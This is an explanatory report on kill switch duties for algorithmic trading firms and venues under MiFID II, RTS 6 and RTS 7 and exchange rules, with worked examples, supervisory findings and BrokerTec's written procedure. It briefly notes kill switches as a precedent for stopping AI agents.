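# Kill switch requirements for algorithmic traders under MiFID II and exchange rules

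## How orders reach an exchange and what a kill switch does

In financial trading, a kill switch is a tool that cancels a participant's unexecuted orders in one action and usually blocks new ones. Firms and exchanges have kill switches because faulty trading software can send wrong orders faster than a person can withdraw them one by one. European Union law requires them at firms that trade by algorithm and at trading venues, which are exchanges and similar platforms that match buy and sell orders. The requirements come from MiFID II (Directive 2014/65/EU), the EU's main directive on financial markets, and two sets of technical standards under it. RTS 6, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), covers trading firms, and RTS 7, its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), covers venues. Both use the term "kill functionality" for a kill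 switch. In the United States, the derivatives platform CME Globex and several stock and options exchanges offer kill switches under their own rules. These arrangements settle who may stop software while it acts on a live market, so they are a possible precedent for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a chain of actions towards a goal without approval of each step.

### What counts as algorithmic trading

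MiFID II defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) keeps the directive's wording in its handbook, where the *algorithmic trading* entry lists the parameters: whether to initiate the order, its timing, price and quantity, and how to manage it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to venues, process orders without setting any parameter, confirm orders, or handle trades after execution.

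Under the text in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, a system has "no or limited human intervention" if it makes even one decision, at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order, according to preset parameters. In its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which is non-binding guidance, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, says that a trader's approval of each order before it goes out makes no difference if an algorithm has already set the price or quantity. The definition of algorithmic trading covers a program that slices a large order into small ones, and a "smart" router that sets anything beyond the choice of venue. It doesn't cover a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity, as long as no algorithm then executes the trade. ESMA regards professional trading without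 algorithms as an exception today, so the rules on kill switches apply to many more firms than the high-speed traders people usually associate with them.

### The path of an order

Suppose a firm's algorithm generates an order to buy 100 shares at €20 each. The order is still only a record in the firm's own system, where it is easiest to stop. The European Commission's RTS 6 requires the firm to run pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the market. They test the price against a permitted range, cap the order's value and volume, and limit the number of messages the firm sends. Another control counts how often a strategy has repeated itself and, after a set number of times, disables the trading system until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The trader in charge and a separate risk control function must also watch the algorithm in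 real time and act where necessary.

The order then leaves through the firm's gateway, the software and connection that put it into the venue's message format and carry it there. A firm that is a member of the venue sends the order under its own trading code, which identifies it to the venue. Other firms often use direct electronic access, in which a client sends orders under a member firm's code. The glossary entry *Direct Electronic Access (DEA)* gives the two forms set out in MiFID II: direct market access, where the client's orders run through the member's infrastructure or a connecting system the member provides, and sponsored access, where they do not.

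Direct electronic access adds a second party who can stop the order. Under RTS 6 every client order must pass through pre-trade controls, and only the member may set their limits, even if the controls run on the venue's or a vendor's machines. The member must also be able to halt all of a client's orders, since it remains responsible for whatever the client does under the member's code. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes how US brokers dealt with the same problem at the time. Some inspected the limits on the customer's server, and some made customers connect through the broker's server. Others set limits on the exchange's server or relied on the limits that exchange staff had set. Every check takes time, and most of the firms interviewed that built their own trading systems admitted to running fewer checks on some strategies to be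 faster.

The order enters the venue through another gateway and passes through the venue's own pre-trade controls on price, value and volume, which RTS 7 requires. It then reaches the matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers. If someone is already offering the shares at €20 or less, the order trades at once. Otherwise, a limit order like this one waits on the order book, the venue's list of open orders, until it trades, expires or is cancelled. Exchanges call such an order working, open or resting. Kill switches exist for this stage because the order has passed every automatic check and can trade at any moment. The firm can send a cancellation, and staff at the venue can delete the order from the book.

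Once the order trades, a clearing house steps in between the two sides. According to the CME Group's *CME Globex Reference Guide*, CME's clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and so guarantees both. It deals with clearing members, which are firms that guarantee a trader's trades to it and bear the loss if the trader fails. CME accepts no connection to Globex without a clearing member's guarantee. A clearing member therefore has its own money at stake in orders it did not write, and CME requires it to set credit limits for each trading firm it guarantees. Those limits apply only before an order is matched. Afterward, the clearing member can call for more collateral or refuse to support further trading, but the trade stands.

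Exchanges send "drop copies", duplicate reports of completed trades, to the trading firm and its clearing member. In 2012 the Chicago Fed found that some exchanges sent these reports within microseconds, while others sent them hours later or at the end of the day. It also found cases in which nobody on the order's path could see a firm's total exposure. A firm may trade on several exchanges and clear through several members, so each exchange and clearing member sees only part of that exposure. Some trading firms could not calculate their own total either.

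### Unexecuted orders and positions

A kill switch acts on unexecuted orders, meaning orders that a participant has sent to a venue but that have not yet traded. It does not change a position, which is what the participant owns or owes after its orders have traded.

Suppose a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders, each to buy 100 shares at €20, and 300 of them have traded by the time someone presses the kill switch. The switch cancels the other 700, which would have committed the firm to another €1.4 million. The firm still owns 30,000 shares, for which it owes €600,000. If the price then falls to €19, it has lost €30,000 on them. It would have lost €100,000 if all 1,000 orders had traded. An order can also be partly filled when the switch is pressed. If 40 of its 100 shares have traded, the switch cancels only the remaining 60.

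To sell the 30,000 shares, the firm has to send new orders. A switch that also blocks new orders therefore stops the firm from selling the shares in the ordinary way on that venue until someone lifts the block. This is one reason the European Commission's RTS 6 requires firms to plan separately for managing outstanding orders and positions.

Undoing a completed trade takes a different power, which venues use sparingly. According to the CME Group guide, a customer who has traded at an unrepresentative price has eight minutes to request a review by telephone. The trade stands if the price is within a range that CME sets for each product. Otherwise, CME normally adjusts the price rather than cancelling the trade. RTS 7 requires European venues to be able to cancel trades when their own volatility controls or trading systems malfunction, but this requirement does not cover faults in a firm's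 own algorithm.

### Cancelling, blocking and switching off

People use "kill" to mean cancelling the orders on the book, blocking new ones, or switching off the algorithm that produces them. Doing only one of these leaves orders on the book or the algorithm running, as the example of the 1,000 orders shows.

| Act taken alone | The 700 unexecuted orders | New orders | The 300 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
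| Cancelling | Leave the book | Can still reach the market | Stand |
| Blocking | Stay on the book and can trade | Cannot reach the market | Stand |
| Switching off the algorithm | Stay on the book and can trade | Stop from this algorithm only | Stand |

Cancelling orders without blocking new ones may achieve very little, because a program that must keep a quote in the market at all times will immediately replace a cancelled quote.

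When CME blocks a firm, its standing policy is to leave the firm's existing orders in place. Staff at its control centre may close a firm's connection port if the firm's messages could harm the market and the firm does not correct the problem in time. CME Group's *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)* explains that the firm's earlier orders remain active, so they can still be filled after the exchange has cut the firm off. Unless the firm has arranged for automatic cancellation on a lost connection, it must cancel them itself through CME's Kill Switch or the FirmSoft order-management tool, or have a registered contact phone the control centre.

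The firm usually switches off the algorithm itself, because the program runs on the firm's computers or its supplier's. But if someone stops an algorithm after it has bought shares and before it sells futures against them, the firm is left holding the shares unhedged. RTS 6 therefore requires that a firm be able to shut an algorithm down without creating disorderly trading conditions.

EU law treats cancelling orders, shutting down an algorithm and suspending a member's access as separate acts. The kill functionality in RTS 6 is a power to cancel orders, and other articles cover shutting down the algorithm. RTS 7 lists the suspension of a member's access separately from the kill functionality. CME's Kill Switch both cancels orders and blocks new ones. Tools with similar names can therefore do different things, so a firm that has one cannot assume that it has covered the other functions.

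### Controls that resemble a kill switch

Pre-trade controls check each incoming order and automatically reject any that fail. A kill switch removes orders that have already passed those checks. It covers cases where each order looks reasonable but the total does not.

Cancel on disconnect automatically cancels a participant's orders when its connection to the venue drops, though CME's version leaves some longer-dated orders in place. It protects a firm that can no longer change or cancel its own orders, but it doesn't stop a faulty algorithm that is still connected.

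A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone in a product or a whole market after a sharp price move, whereas a kill switch removes one participant's orders while others keep trading. A halt does not necessarily clear the order book. For example, during the brief automatic pauses that CME imposes after rapid price moves, participants can still enter, change and cancel most orders.

Circuit breakers also trigger only when the price moves. One exchange told Chicago Fed researchers that it could detect a runaway algorithm with a significant price impact, but could miss one that built up a position slowly. Losses from a slowly built position may never trigger a halt, so someone has to notice them and act.

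### Why regulators and exchanges wanted kill switches

Demand for kill switches grew out of a series of failures in the early 2010s. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within the hour. In 2012, software faults disrupted the stock-market debuts of Facebook and the exchange operator BATS, and on 1 August the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes. A kill switch would not have addressed all of these failures. The Chicago Fed listed it among the controls that might have contained Knight's loss, along with limits on order rates, positions and losses. For the two debuts, it recommended better development and testing at the exchanges.

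Its interviews with more than 30 market professionals and technology vendors suggested that the problem extended beyond the public cases. Every exchange interviewed had experienced at least one out-of-control algorithm, as had two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms (firms that trade with their own money) and two of the four clearing firms. The sample was small, and the researchers found no clear pattern in the causes. One firm had two such incidents, the second caused by a bug introduced while fixing the first. Testing and pre-trade checks had evidently not been enough at these firms, which strengthened the argument for a way to stop orders already in the market.

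## What EU and UK rules require of trading firms

Article 17(1) of MiFID II requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls, so that its trading systems are resilient, have enough capacity, keep within suitable limits and do not send erroneous orders or contribute to a disorderly market. The firm must also have business continuity arrangements in case those systems fail. Article 12 of RTS 6 adds to these general duties an explicit requirement for a kill switch, which Article 17(1) does not mention. RTS 6 has applied directly in every EU member state since 3 January 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU.

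### The three paragraphs of Article 12

The first paragraph of Article 12 requires a firm to be able to cancel its unexecuted orders "immediately, as an emergency measure". The firm must be able to cancel "any or all" of them, at some or all of the venues it connects to, so a switch that can only cancel everything is not enough. The firm complies by having this ability. The article does not specify when the firm must use it, or define "immediately" in seconds. The reference to an emergency distinguishes the switch from the routine cancellations that a market-making program (one that continuously offers to buy and sell) sends all day as prices move.

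The second paragraph includes orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where the firm has them, clients, so a firm with clients cannot limit the switch to its own trading. Nor does the paragraph limit the switch to orders generated by an algorithm. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA accepts that a firm trading both with and without algorithms need not apply the RTS 6 pre-trade controls to its non-algorithmic trading. It makes no such exception for kill functionality, so a firm that left its traders' manual orders outside the switch would be taking a legal risk.

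The third paragraph requires the firm to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order it has sent to a venue. In the preamble to RTS 6, the European Commission explains that withdrawing orders is effective only if the firm always knows who or what is responsible for them. Otherwise, a firm with one faulty algorithm among twenty would have to cancel the orders of all twenty, or search for the faulty algorithm's orders while the market moved.

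Article 12 covers only cancellation. It does not require the firm to block new orders or to tell the venue or the regulator that it has used the switch, and it has no rule on who may restart trading. Other articles of RTS 6 fill some of these gaps.

### One decision across several systems

In *Kill functionality* (2017), a published answer to a question about the rules, ESMA says that a firm with several trading systems that do not share software does not have to integrate them so that one button cancels every order in every asset class, for the firm and its clients. The kill functionality can combine procedures with switches, as long as the firm adapts them to its systems. For a firm with one unified system, ESMA suggests a button at the highest level, with "adequate and gradual procedures" to limit the risk of disorder. In every case, the firm must be able to withdraw all its orders, or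 any subset of them, immediately through a single decision.

Suppose a firm has 4,000 unexecuted orders, sent from three systems to five venues. One system makes markets in shares on three of the venues. Another trades futures on the other two and hedges the shares the first system buys. The third sends clients' orders.

| System | Venue 1 | Venue 2 | Venue 3 | Venue 4 | Venue 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
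| Shares | 1,200 | 800 | 400 | – | – | 2,400 |
| Futures | – | – | – | 500 | 100 | 600 |
| Clients | 300 | – | 200 | – | 500 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,500 | 800 | 600 | 500 | 600 | 4,000 |

Each system has its own cancel button, and no screen shows all three. The firm can keep this setup because ESMA asks only that a single decision be enough to cancel everything. If the head of risk makes that decision, she calls the three operators on an open line, each presses a button, and the 4,000 orders are withdrawn from the five venues. If the head of the client desk also had to consent before the third system's 1,000 orders were cancelled, the firm would need two decisions and would no longer meet ESMA's test. The phone procedure also depends on people being at their desks. If nobody on the futures desk answers, 600 orders stay on the book.

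Cancelling only some of the orders is harder. To withdraw only from Venue 3, the firm has to cancel 400 orders in one system and 200 in another, so both systems need a filter by venue. If one faulty algorithm sent 700 of the 2,400 share orders, the firm can single them out only if each order has a label naming the algorithm that sent it. Without those labels, the firm must also cancel the 1,700 sound orders.

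Cancelling all orders also has a drawback, because it removes the futures orders the firm was using to hedge shares it already owns. This may be why ESMA mentions gradual procedures, although it does not explain how they fit with an immediate withdrawal. A sensible reading is that the firm should prepare steps of increasing scope, from one algorithm to one venue to the whole firm, and be able to take any of them immediately.

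### Who may trigger the switch

Article 12 gives the power to "an investment firm" and does not specify an officer, so the firm chooses who may use the switch. RTS 6 requires a policy on using the kill functionality but does not prescribe what the policy must contain. The policy is the natural place to record the firm's choice.

Article 2 is the only article that deals with access to the kill functionality. It requires that compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules, at all times either have direct access themselves or be in contact with the people in the firm who do. A compliance officer may therefore have no access to the kill functionality and have to call someone who does. Article 2 doesn't specify whether that person must act on the call.

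The staffing rules in Article 3 require a firm to employ enough people who understand its systems, strategies and legal obligations, and to keep their skills up to date. The firm must also give risk and compliance staff enough authority to challenge those responsible for algorithmic trading when the trading becomes disorderly or looks like market abuse. This does not include authority to cancel a trader's orders, so a firm that wants its risk staff to have that power must grant it in its own policy.

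Two further provisions affect how many people should have access. Under the preamble to RTS 6, governance should reduce dependence on a single person or unit, which favours giving access to several people. Article 18, on security, requires the firm to identify everyone with critical access rights to its IT systems, restrict their number and monitor what they do. The firm therefore needs enough people with access for someone always to be reachable, but few enough to supervise.

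Under RTS 6, people outside the firm can ask it to use its kill switch but cannot operate the switch themselves. Regulators, trading venues, clearing members, clearing houses and providers of direct electronic access must be able to reach the firm's real-time monitoring staff at all times. The firm must periodically test its contact procedures, including its out-of-hours procedures, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in time in an emergency.

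The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and the largest investment firms in the UK, sets more detailed expectations. Its supervisory statement on algorithmic trading (PRA, 2018) asks firms to assign ownership of their "kill-switch controls", which are manual and automated controls that stop trading or prevent user access and that only manual intervention can reverse. The written procedure must identify who has authority to restart trading and list what to consider when deciding whether to stop or restart. The firm must also specify what happens to outstanding orders when someone activates the controls, and must periodically check how fast the procedure works.

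The PRA's definition focuses on stopping trading, whereas Article 12 focuses on cancelling orders. A bank that has to satisfy both needs a switch that cancels open orders and blocks new ones, with a named person in charge of the restart, which is more than RTS 6 alone requires. The PRA also applies its statement to unregulated instruments, such as spot foreign exchange (currency bought for prompt delivery). But the statement sets out supervisory expectations rather than legal rules, and it covers only firms that the PRA regulates.

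### Monitoring, blocking and positions

Staff must know about a fault before they can decide to use the kill switch. Article 16 of RTS 6 requires the firm's real-time monitoring systems to generate an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, the only deadline in RTS 6 that is set in seconds. Staff must then take remedial action "as soon as possible", which the preamble qualifies by referring to reasonable efficiency and expenditure.

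Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, an average of about $163,000 a second. At that rate, a five-second wait for an alert would cost about $800,000. The other 99.8 per cent of the loss would build up while people work out what is happening and what to do, and RTS 6 sets no time limit for that stage.

The risk function that watches the alerts alongside the trader must not report to that trader. In its 2026 briefing, ESMA says it would not accept the head of a trading desk or an IT department as independent. The head of the desk is too close to its traders, and the IT department lacks the powers and procedures to challenge them. ESMA lists several possible responses to an alert, including using the kill functionality, cancelling orders, withdrawing from the market, and narrower steps such as stopping an algorithm in one instrument or for one client. It leaves the firm to define in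 advance which alert leads to which response.

The pre-trade controls in Article 15 block some new orders, which Article 12 does not require. Besides the limits on price, size and messages, the firm must set market and credit risk limits that reflect its capital, strategy and clearing arrangements. It must automatically block or cancel orders that threaten to breach its own risk thresholds, and orders from a trader who lacks permission for the instrument. The firm may send a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management function verifies it and a designated individual authorises it. A firm could stop all new orders by setting these limits to zero, but RTS 6 does not oblige it to link them to the kill switch.

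Unless a firm plans for it, the cap on messages could slow down its kill switch. The cap covers cancellations as well as new orders, and Article 15 makes no exception for emergencies. A system that cancels 2,400 orders one at a time sends 2,400 messages, perhaps just after a runaway algorithm has used up most of the allowance.

Article 17 covers the positions that remain after the orders are cancelled. The firm must monitor its market and credit risk continuously and be able to calculate in real time its own outstanding exposure and that of its traders and clients. It must also compare its own logs with the records of venues, brokers and clearing members, in real time where they supply the data in real time. After a kill, this comparison shows whether the orders the firm believes it has cancelled have left the book.

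When a post-trade control detects a problem, the firm must take appropriate action, which may include shutting down the algorithm or withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. For derivatives, the firm must also limit the size of its positions. These measures don't close positions automatically, so the firm still has to decide how and when to trade out of them.

### Testing the switch and planning for its failure

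The duty to test the kill functionality comes from Article 10, on stress testing, not from Article 12. Each year, the firm must check that the procedures and controls in Articles 12 to 18 can withstand heavy order flow or market stress. The tests must include twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months, and must not affect live trading. Testing under heavy load is more informative than testing in quiet conditions, because a switch that works when traffic is light may fail when a faulty program is flooding the same gateway. RTS 6 does not specify how quickly the switch must cancel orders during the test.

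Before deploying an algorithm, the firm must also test that it can switch the algorithm off in stressed conditions. ESMA's 2026 briefing gives a modification of "kill switch logic" as an example of a change to risk controls after which it would be good practice to consider testing again. The briefing's only other reference to kill switches is the one about alerts.

The stress tests form part of an annual self-assessment under Article 9. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit reviews it if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then remedy any deficiencies. ESMA expects the firm to record in the assessment whether it considers itself compliant with each relevant article of RTS 6. A firm that follows this guidance therefore states in writing each year whether it considers its kill functionality compliant.

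Article 14, on business continuity, requires the firm to plan for the loss of systems, staff, offices, suppliers, data centres and critical data. The plans must contain the usage policy for the kill functionality, arrangements for shutting down the algorithm or trading system, and an alternative way of managing outstanding orders and positions. The alternative matters most when the switch itself is unavailable. If the data centre running the switch loses power, for example, the firm needs another way to manage its orders, such as calling the venue's staff. The plans must suit each venue the firm uses, include staff training and, where appropriate, provide for a timely return to trading. The firm must review and test them every year.

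### Clients' orders and clearing members

A firm that lets clients trade under its code through direct electronic access takes on these duties even if it uses no algorithms itself, because its clients may use them. Article 20 requires the provider to run its own surveillance, pre-trade controls, real-time monitoring and post-trade controls on each client's orders, separate from the client's own. Article 20 does not list the kill switch required by Article 12, but that requirement already covers clients' orders. Article 21 also requires the provider to be able to halt a client's orders and to suspend or withdraw the client's access.

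To do so selectively, the provider must give each client, and each of the client's desks and traders, a unique identification code. If a client passes its access on to clients of its own, the provider must be able to tell their order flows apart, but it need not know who is behind each one. It can therefore cut off a faulty flow without knowing whose it is, and has to ask its own client to find out.

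If the client is an authorised investment firm, both firms need a kill switch over the same orders. ESMA holds the client directly responsible for its own compliance, but the provider remains responsible too. RTS 6 does not specify whose decision prevails if only one firm wants to cancel. In practice the provider's decision prevails, because it can always withdraw the client's access. If the client is not subject to MiFID II, the provider is solely responsible.

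RTS 6 gives clearing members no comparable power to cancel a client's orders. Articles 24 to 27 require a firm that clears for others to assess each client's credit strength, internal risk controls and trading strategy before taking it on, and to review the client annually. The firm must also set trading and position limits and monitor them as close to real time as possible. It can manage a breach through collateral and "other appropriate means", but the Commission does not list cancelling orders among them. A clearing member that wants to stop orders it will have to pay for must obtain that power by contract or through the venue.

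### What supervisors have found

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. The FCA read each firm's latest self-assessment and validation report, requested further data and met the firms. It found that self-assessments had improved since its previous review, in 2018, and that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many firms ran those controls on an internal server, so an order that breached them could not leave the firm's gateway.

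The published findings contain nothing on kill functionality, so they don't show whether the ten firms' switches work, how quickly they work, or whether anyone has used them. Several of the weaknesses they report could still make a switch harder to use well. Some firms had not clearly defined who owned the pre-trade and post-trade controls. Some compliance staff understood the algorithms too poorly to challenge the traders, and some inventories of algorithms did not record who had approval to operate each one. A compliance officer at such a firm may have access to the switch but not know which algorithm to stop or whom to call. Some self-assessments skipped parts of RTS 6, including IT outsourcing and compliance training. The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and, where it thought it appropriate, asked for attestations (formal confirmations) to make sure the firm improved.

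ESMA has concentrated on keeping bad orders out of the market. After an erroneous Citigroup order caused a flash crash in Nordic shares in 2022, ESMA and the national regulators jointly examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024. Most firms had built such controls into their trading, but their practices differed and were "not always robust". In response, ESMA advised in its 2026 briefing that firms should have "hard blocks", limits that a trader cannot override, and preferably also "soft blocks", which warn the trader before an order reaches a limit.

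ESMA also wants firms to check the running total when an algorithm slices up a large order. If an order to sell 100,000 shares is split into slices of 1,000, every slice passes a limit of 5,000 shares, even if the algorithm gets stuck in a loop and sends 300 slices instead of 100. A check on the total stops the algorithm after the hundredth slice, before anyone needs the kill switch. ESMA expects firms to collect statistics on how often their pre-trade controls have acted, but it does not ask for such figures on kill functionality, so supervisors will learn much less about the use of kill switches.

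The briefing matters most for the kill switch when a firm outsources. Under RTS 6, a firm remains fully responsible for trading software it buys in or outsources. ESMA adds that the contract should let the firm monitor, suspend or terminate the algorithmic trading unconditionally, without the supplier's consent or intervention. If the supplier in the earlier example ran the client system and the firm had to ask the supplier to activate the kill switch, the firm would not meet that standard. However, firms and national regulators do not have to explain departures from the briefing.

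### ESMA's remarks on artificial intelligence

ESMA (2026) said it included a section on AI in its briefing because of the extended use of AI in algorithmic trading. Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 deals with AI specifically. ESMA recommends that firms use two existing provisions to show that they control it: the annual self-assessment, and the rule that compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. It infers from the second that the systems should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions. It also warns that many small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change, and says that retraining a machine-learning component may call for new tests.

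The EU's AI Act adds little for now. AI-based algorithmic trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, although the list is reviewed annually. Transparency duties may apply to a trading system that meets the Act's definition of an AI system if it is meant to interact directly with people.

ESMA does not ask for a different kind of kill switch in its passages on AI. Article 12 arguably needs no change, because a switch that cancels orders works the same way whatever produced them. Tracing orders to their source may be harder. ESMA describes firms in which advanced AI, including reinforcement learning and generative models, produces trading signals and a conventional algorithm turns them into orders, often with no human intervention. If one model feeds ten such algorithms and starts to go wrong, the firm needs to find every order that originated with the model, but the label on each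 order may name only the algorithm that sent it.

The Commission's preamble distinguishes between algorithms that decide what to trade and algorithms that carry out the decision, but Article 12 refers only to the "trading algorithm" responsible. Firms that use high-frequency techniques must already record the person or algorithm behind each investment decision. Other firms would be wise to do the same if they want to be able to stop one model without stopping everything.

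### The UK text and pending changes

The UK took RTS 6 into its own law when it left the EU. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys lists the Article 12 kill switch among the key provisions of the UK version. The copy on the UK government's legislation website keeps the EU wording of the article's three paragraphs, including the references to the EU directive, though it may not include every later amendment. The FCA can change inherited EU standards through its own legal instruments, as it has done with Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/587, another standard in this group. The core duty appears to be the same in both texts, and the main difference for firms is in the guidance, which includes the PRA's statement in the UK and ESMA's briefing in the EU.

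The FCA proposes to remove short-selling flags (markers for sales of shares the seller does not own) from the order records that RTS 6 requires, according to the National Law Review's *FCA Consults on Guidance and Transitional Provisions*. This amendment does not concern the kill switch. It is part of a wider reform of transaction reporting that takes effect on 3 April 2028, and comments are due by 6 November 2026. In the EU, ESMA presented its 2026 briefing as a complement to the existing requirements and did not change the text of RTS 6.

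## What EU and UK rules require of trading venues

RTS 6 makes the firm responsible for cancelling its own orders. RTS 7 requires the trading venue to have its own kill switch, which can delete a firm's orders from the book even when the firm has lost its connection or its data centre. The venue's staff also see how one member's orders affect other members' trading, so they may notice a runaway algorithm before the firm does. But they cannot see whether an order hedges a position the firm holds elsewhere.

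The FCA's *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions*, the UK copy of Article 18 of RTS 7, requires every venue to limit the number of orders each member can send per second, have mechanisms to manage volatility, and run pre-trade controls. To support these measures, the venue must be able to ask members about their controls, suspend access, operate a kill functionality, cancel trades when its own systems malfunction, and spread incoming orders across its gateways.

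### When the venue must be able to cancel orders

Article 18 ties the kill functionality to three circumstances. One is a request from a member, or from a sponsored access client (one whose orders bypass the member's infrastructure), that is technically unable to delete its own orders. For example, if a firm's gateway fails while 300 of its orders are on the book, the firm can no longer send cancellations, but it can phone the venue and ask it to cancel them. On a strict reading, this circumstance does not cover a firm that can still cancel its own orders but would prefer the venue to do it.

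The venue must also be able to cancel orders, without a request, when the book contains erroneous duplicates. For example, a gateway might fail to record that the venue has accepted an order to buy 100 shares and send it nine more times. The duplicates have to be erroneous because a trader may have good reason to place several identical orders. If a faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders at slightly different prices, those orders are errors but not duplicates.

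If a member running an algorithm like that does not ask for help, the venue can cancel the member's orders only after suspending the member. Either the market operator (the company that runs the venue) or the competent authority (the national regulator) can initiate the suspension.

The kill provision for trading venues in Article 18 does not require immediate cancellation or set a deadline, whereas Article 12 of RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel orders "immediately". Article 18's kill provision also does not require a venue to block new orders when it cancels existing ones, but the venue can block them under its separate power to suspend access.

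### Who may ask for a suspension

A venue may suspend a member or an individual trader on its own initiative or at the request of several other parties. The parties who can request a suspension differ slightly from those who can have orders cancelled.

| Party | Suspending access | Cancelling unexecuted orders |
|---|---|---|
| Venue | On its own initiative | For erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension by the market operator |
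| Member | May request its own suspension | May request if technically unable to delete its orders |
| Sponsored access client | Not listed | May request if technically unable to delete its orders |
| Clearing member | May request | Not listed |
| Clearing house | May request if its own rules provide for it | Not listed |
| National regulator | May request | After a suspension it has initiated |

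The gap matters most to clearing members. RTS 6 gives them no power to cancel a client's orders, and Article 18 only partly makes up for that. Suppose a trading firm has 500 orders on the book, and its clearing member fears the firm is about to fail. The clearing member asks the venue to suspend the firm, and the venue agrees. The suspension stops new orders, but the 500 existing ones can still trade, and the clearing member has to guarantee any resulting trades.

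Whether the venue may then cancel the 500 orders depends on who "initiated" the suspension. The clearing member asked for it, but the venue decided on it and carried it out. Article 18 distinguishes a suspension on the venue's initiative from one at somebody's request, which suggests that a clearing member's request does not by itself allow the venue to cancel the orders. The venue could avoid the problem by treating the suspension as its own initiative, but it would be safer for a clearing member if the venue's rules settled this in advance.

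Article 18 requires the venue to have a policy on suspending access but leaves its contents to the venue, including who may lift a suspension and on what conditions.

### Published policies and checks on members

RTS 7 requires more disclosure about kill switches than RTS 6 does. A venue must publish its policies and arrangements for its Article 18 powers, including the kill functionality, and for its members' duty to operate their own kill functionality. Its policy on cancelling orders and trades must cover timing, procedures, reporting, disputes and ways to minimise erroneous trades. The venue may withhold the exact number of orders it allows per second and the exact settings of its volatility mechanisms, presumably because traders could otherwise trade up to the limits. It must keep full records of its policies for at least five years.

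The venue also has to check its members' arrangements. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS), on the volume cap* (2025) sets out these duties in a draft of a new version of RTS 7. Under the draft, a venue's conditions for members must include a policy on the use of the kill functionality. The venue assesses applicants against its conditions and reviews existing members once a year, taking into account the scale and potential impact of their trading. Its penalties for members that do not meet the conditions must include suspension and loss of membership.

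The draft's testing requirements are weaker. A member must pass the venue's conformance tests, which check that its systems work properly with the venue's, before it deploys or substantially updates an algorithm. The listed tests cover ordinary cancellation and cancel on disconnect, but not the member's kill switch. A member can therefore pass without showing that it can cancel 4,000 orders at once.

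The draft requires venues to monitor members' orders in real time, both individually and in total, with alerts within five seconds. Compliance staff must always have access to the kill functionality or direct contact with people who do, much as RTS 6 requires at firms. A venue's systems must be able to handle twice the highest number of messages per second recorded in the previous five years. Cancellations count towards that figure, so the venue has to allow for a burst of them when it plans capacity.

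### One venue's written procedure

CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019) describes how one venue turned Article 18 into instructions for its staff. It covers BrokerTec's multilateral trading facility, a type of trading venue under MiFID II, where customers traded European government bonds and repo (short-term loans secured on bonds). BrokerTec could cancel a single order, all of a customer's orders, or all customers' orders in one instrument, and the steps depended on who wanted the orders cancelled. The UK was still in the EU at the time, and the venue may have changed its procedure since.

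A customer who wanted an order cancelled phoned Customer Support and also sent an email giving the trader's identity, the order number, whether the order was to buy or sell, the amount, the price and the customer's legal entity identifier (a standard code for a company). Support staff checked that the request was authorised and that the order had not traded. They then had a supervisor check the cancellation, in what the policy calls a "four-eye check", before carrying it out. Afterwards they documented the cancellation and emailed the customer a confirmation.

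BrokerTec did not require the customer to prove beforehand that it was technically unable to cancel. It might ask afterwards what had gone wrong and whether a technical failure had disabled the customer's own kill functionality. This order is sensible because a firm may take hours to find out why its system failed. BrokerTec recorded any use of the venue's switch by a customer that traded by algorithm and considered it in that customer's annual risk assessment.

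BrokerTec's monitoring or a call from a customer might reveal duplicate or erroneous orders. Support staff then had to confirm with the customer that the orders were wrong, check that the orders had not traded, and consult the supervisor. The policy does not specify what staff should do if the customer did not answer. If the customer had not sent the duplicate, the venue's technical teams investigated, since the fault might lie in BrokerTec's systems. If the customer's algorithm had sent it, the incident went into the annual risk assessment.

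The policy also allowed cancellation for other reasons, such as a market abuse investigation. Calling the customer in such a case could alert a suspect, so staff might have to speak to the regulator first. BrokerTec required management approval and a written justification for these decisions.

An authorised person at a clearing house could ask BrokerTec to cancel the orders of a member that had defaulted and could no longer meet its margin or settlement commitments. BrokerTec's head of compliance then contacted the head of Customer Support, whose staff cancelled the orders, confirmed this to compliance, and only then told the member. If either head was unavailable, the next most senior person in the team took over. If two people were equally senior, the one with more years of experience did so.

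The FCA or another relevant authority, including a government's debt management office, could instruct BrokerTec to suspend an instrument or a customer's trading. The head of compliance received the instruction and arranged the response with Customer Support and management. BrokerTec announced an instrument's suspension to the market, but followed the regulator's guidance on what to tell an individual customer.

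BrokerTec was prepared to cancel orders in circumstances that Article 18 does not list: erroneous orders that were not duplicates, orders under investigation for market abuse, and a member's orders at a clearing house's request. It evidently treated the article as a minimum requirement. The wording permits that reading, because it requires venues to be able to cancel orders in the listed circumstances and does not expressly prohibit cancelling them in others. A member that lost money when a venue cancelled its orders might argue that the list is exhaustive, so a venue is safer if its own rules state the wider power. BrokerTec's policy does not list clearing members among those who could start a cancellation.

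### What the human steps mean for speed

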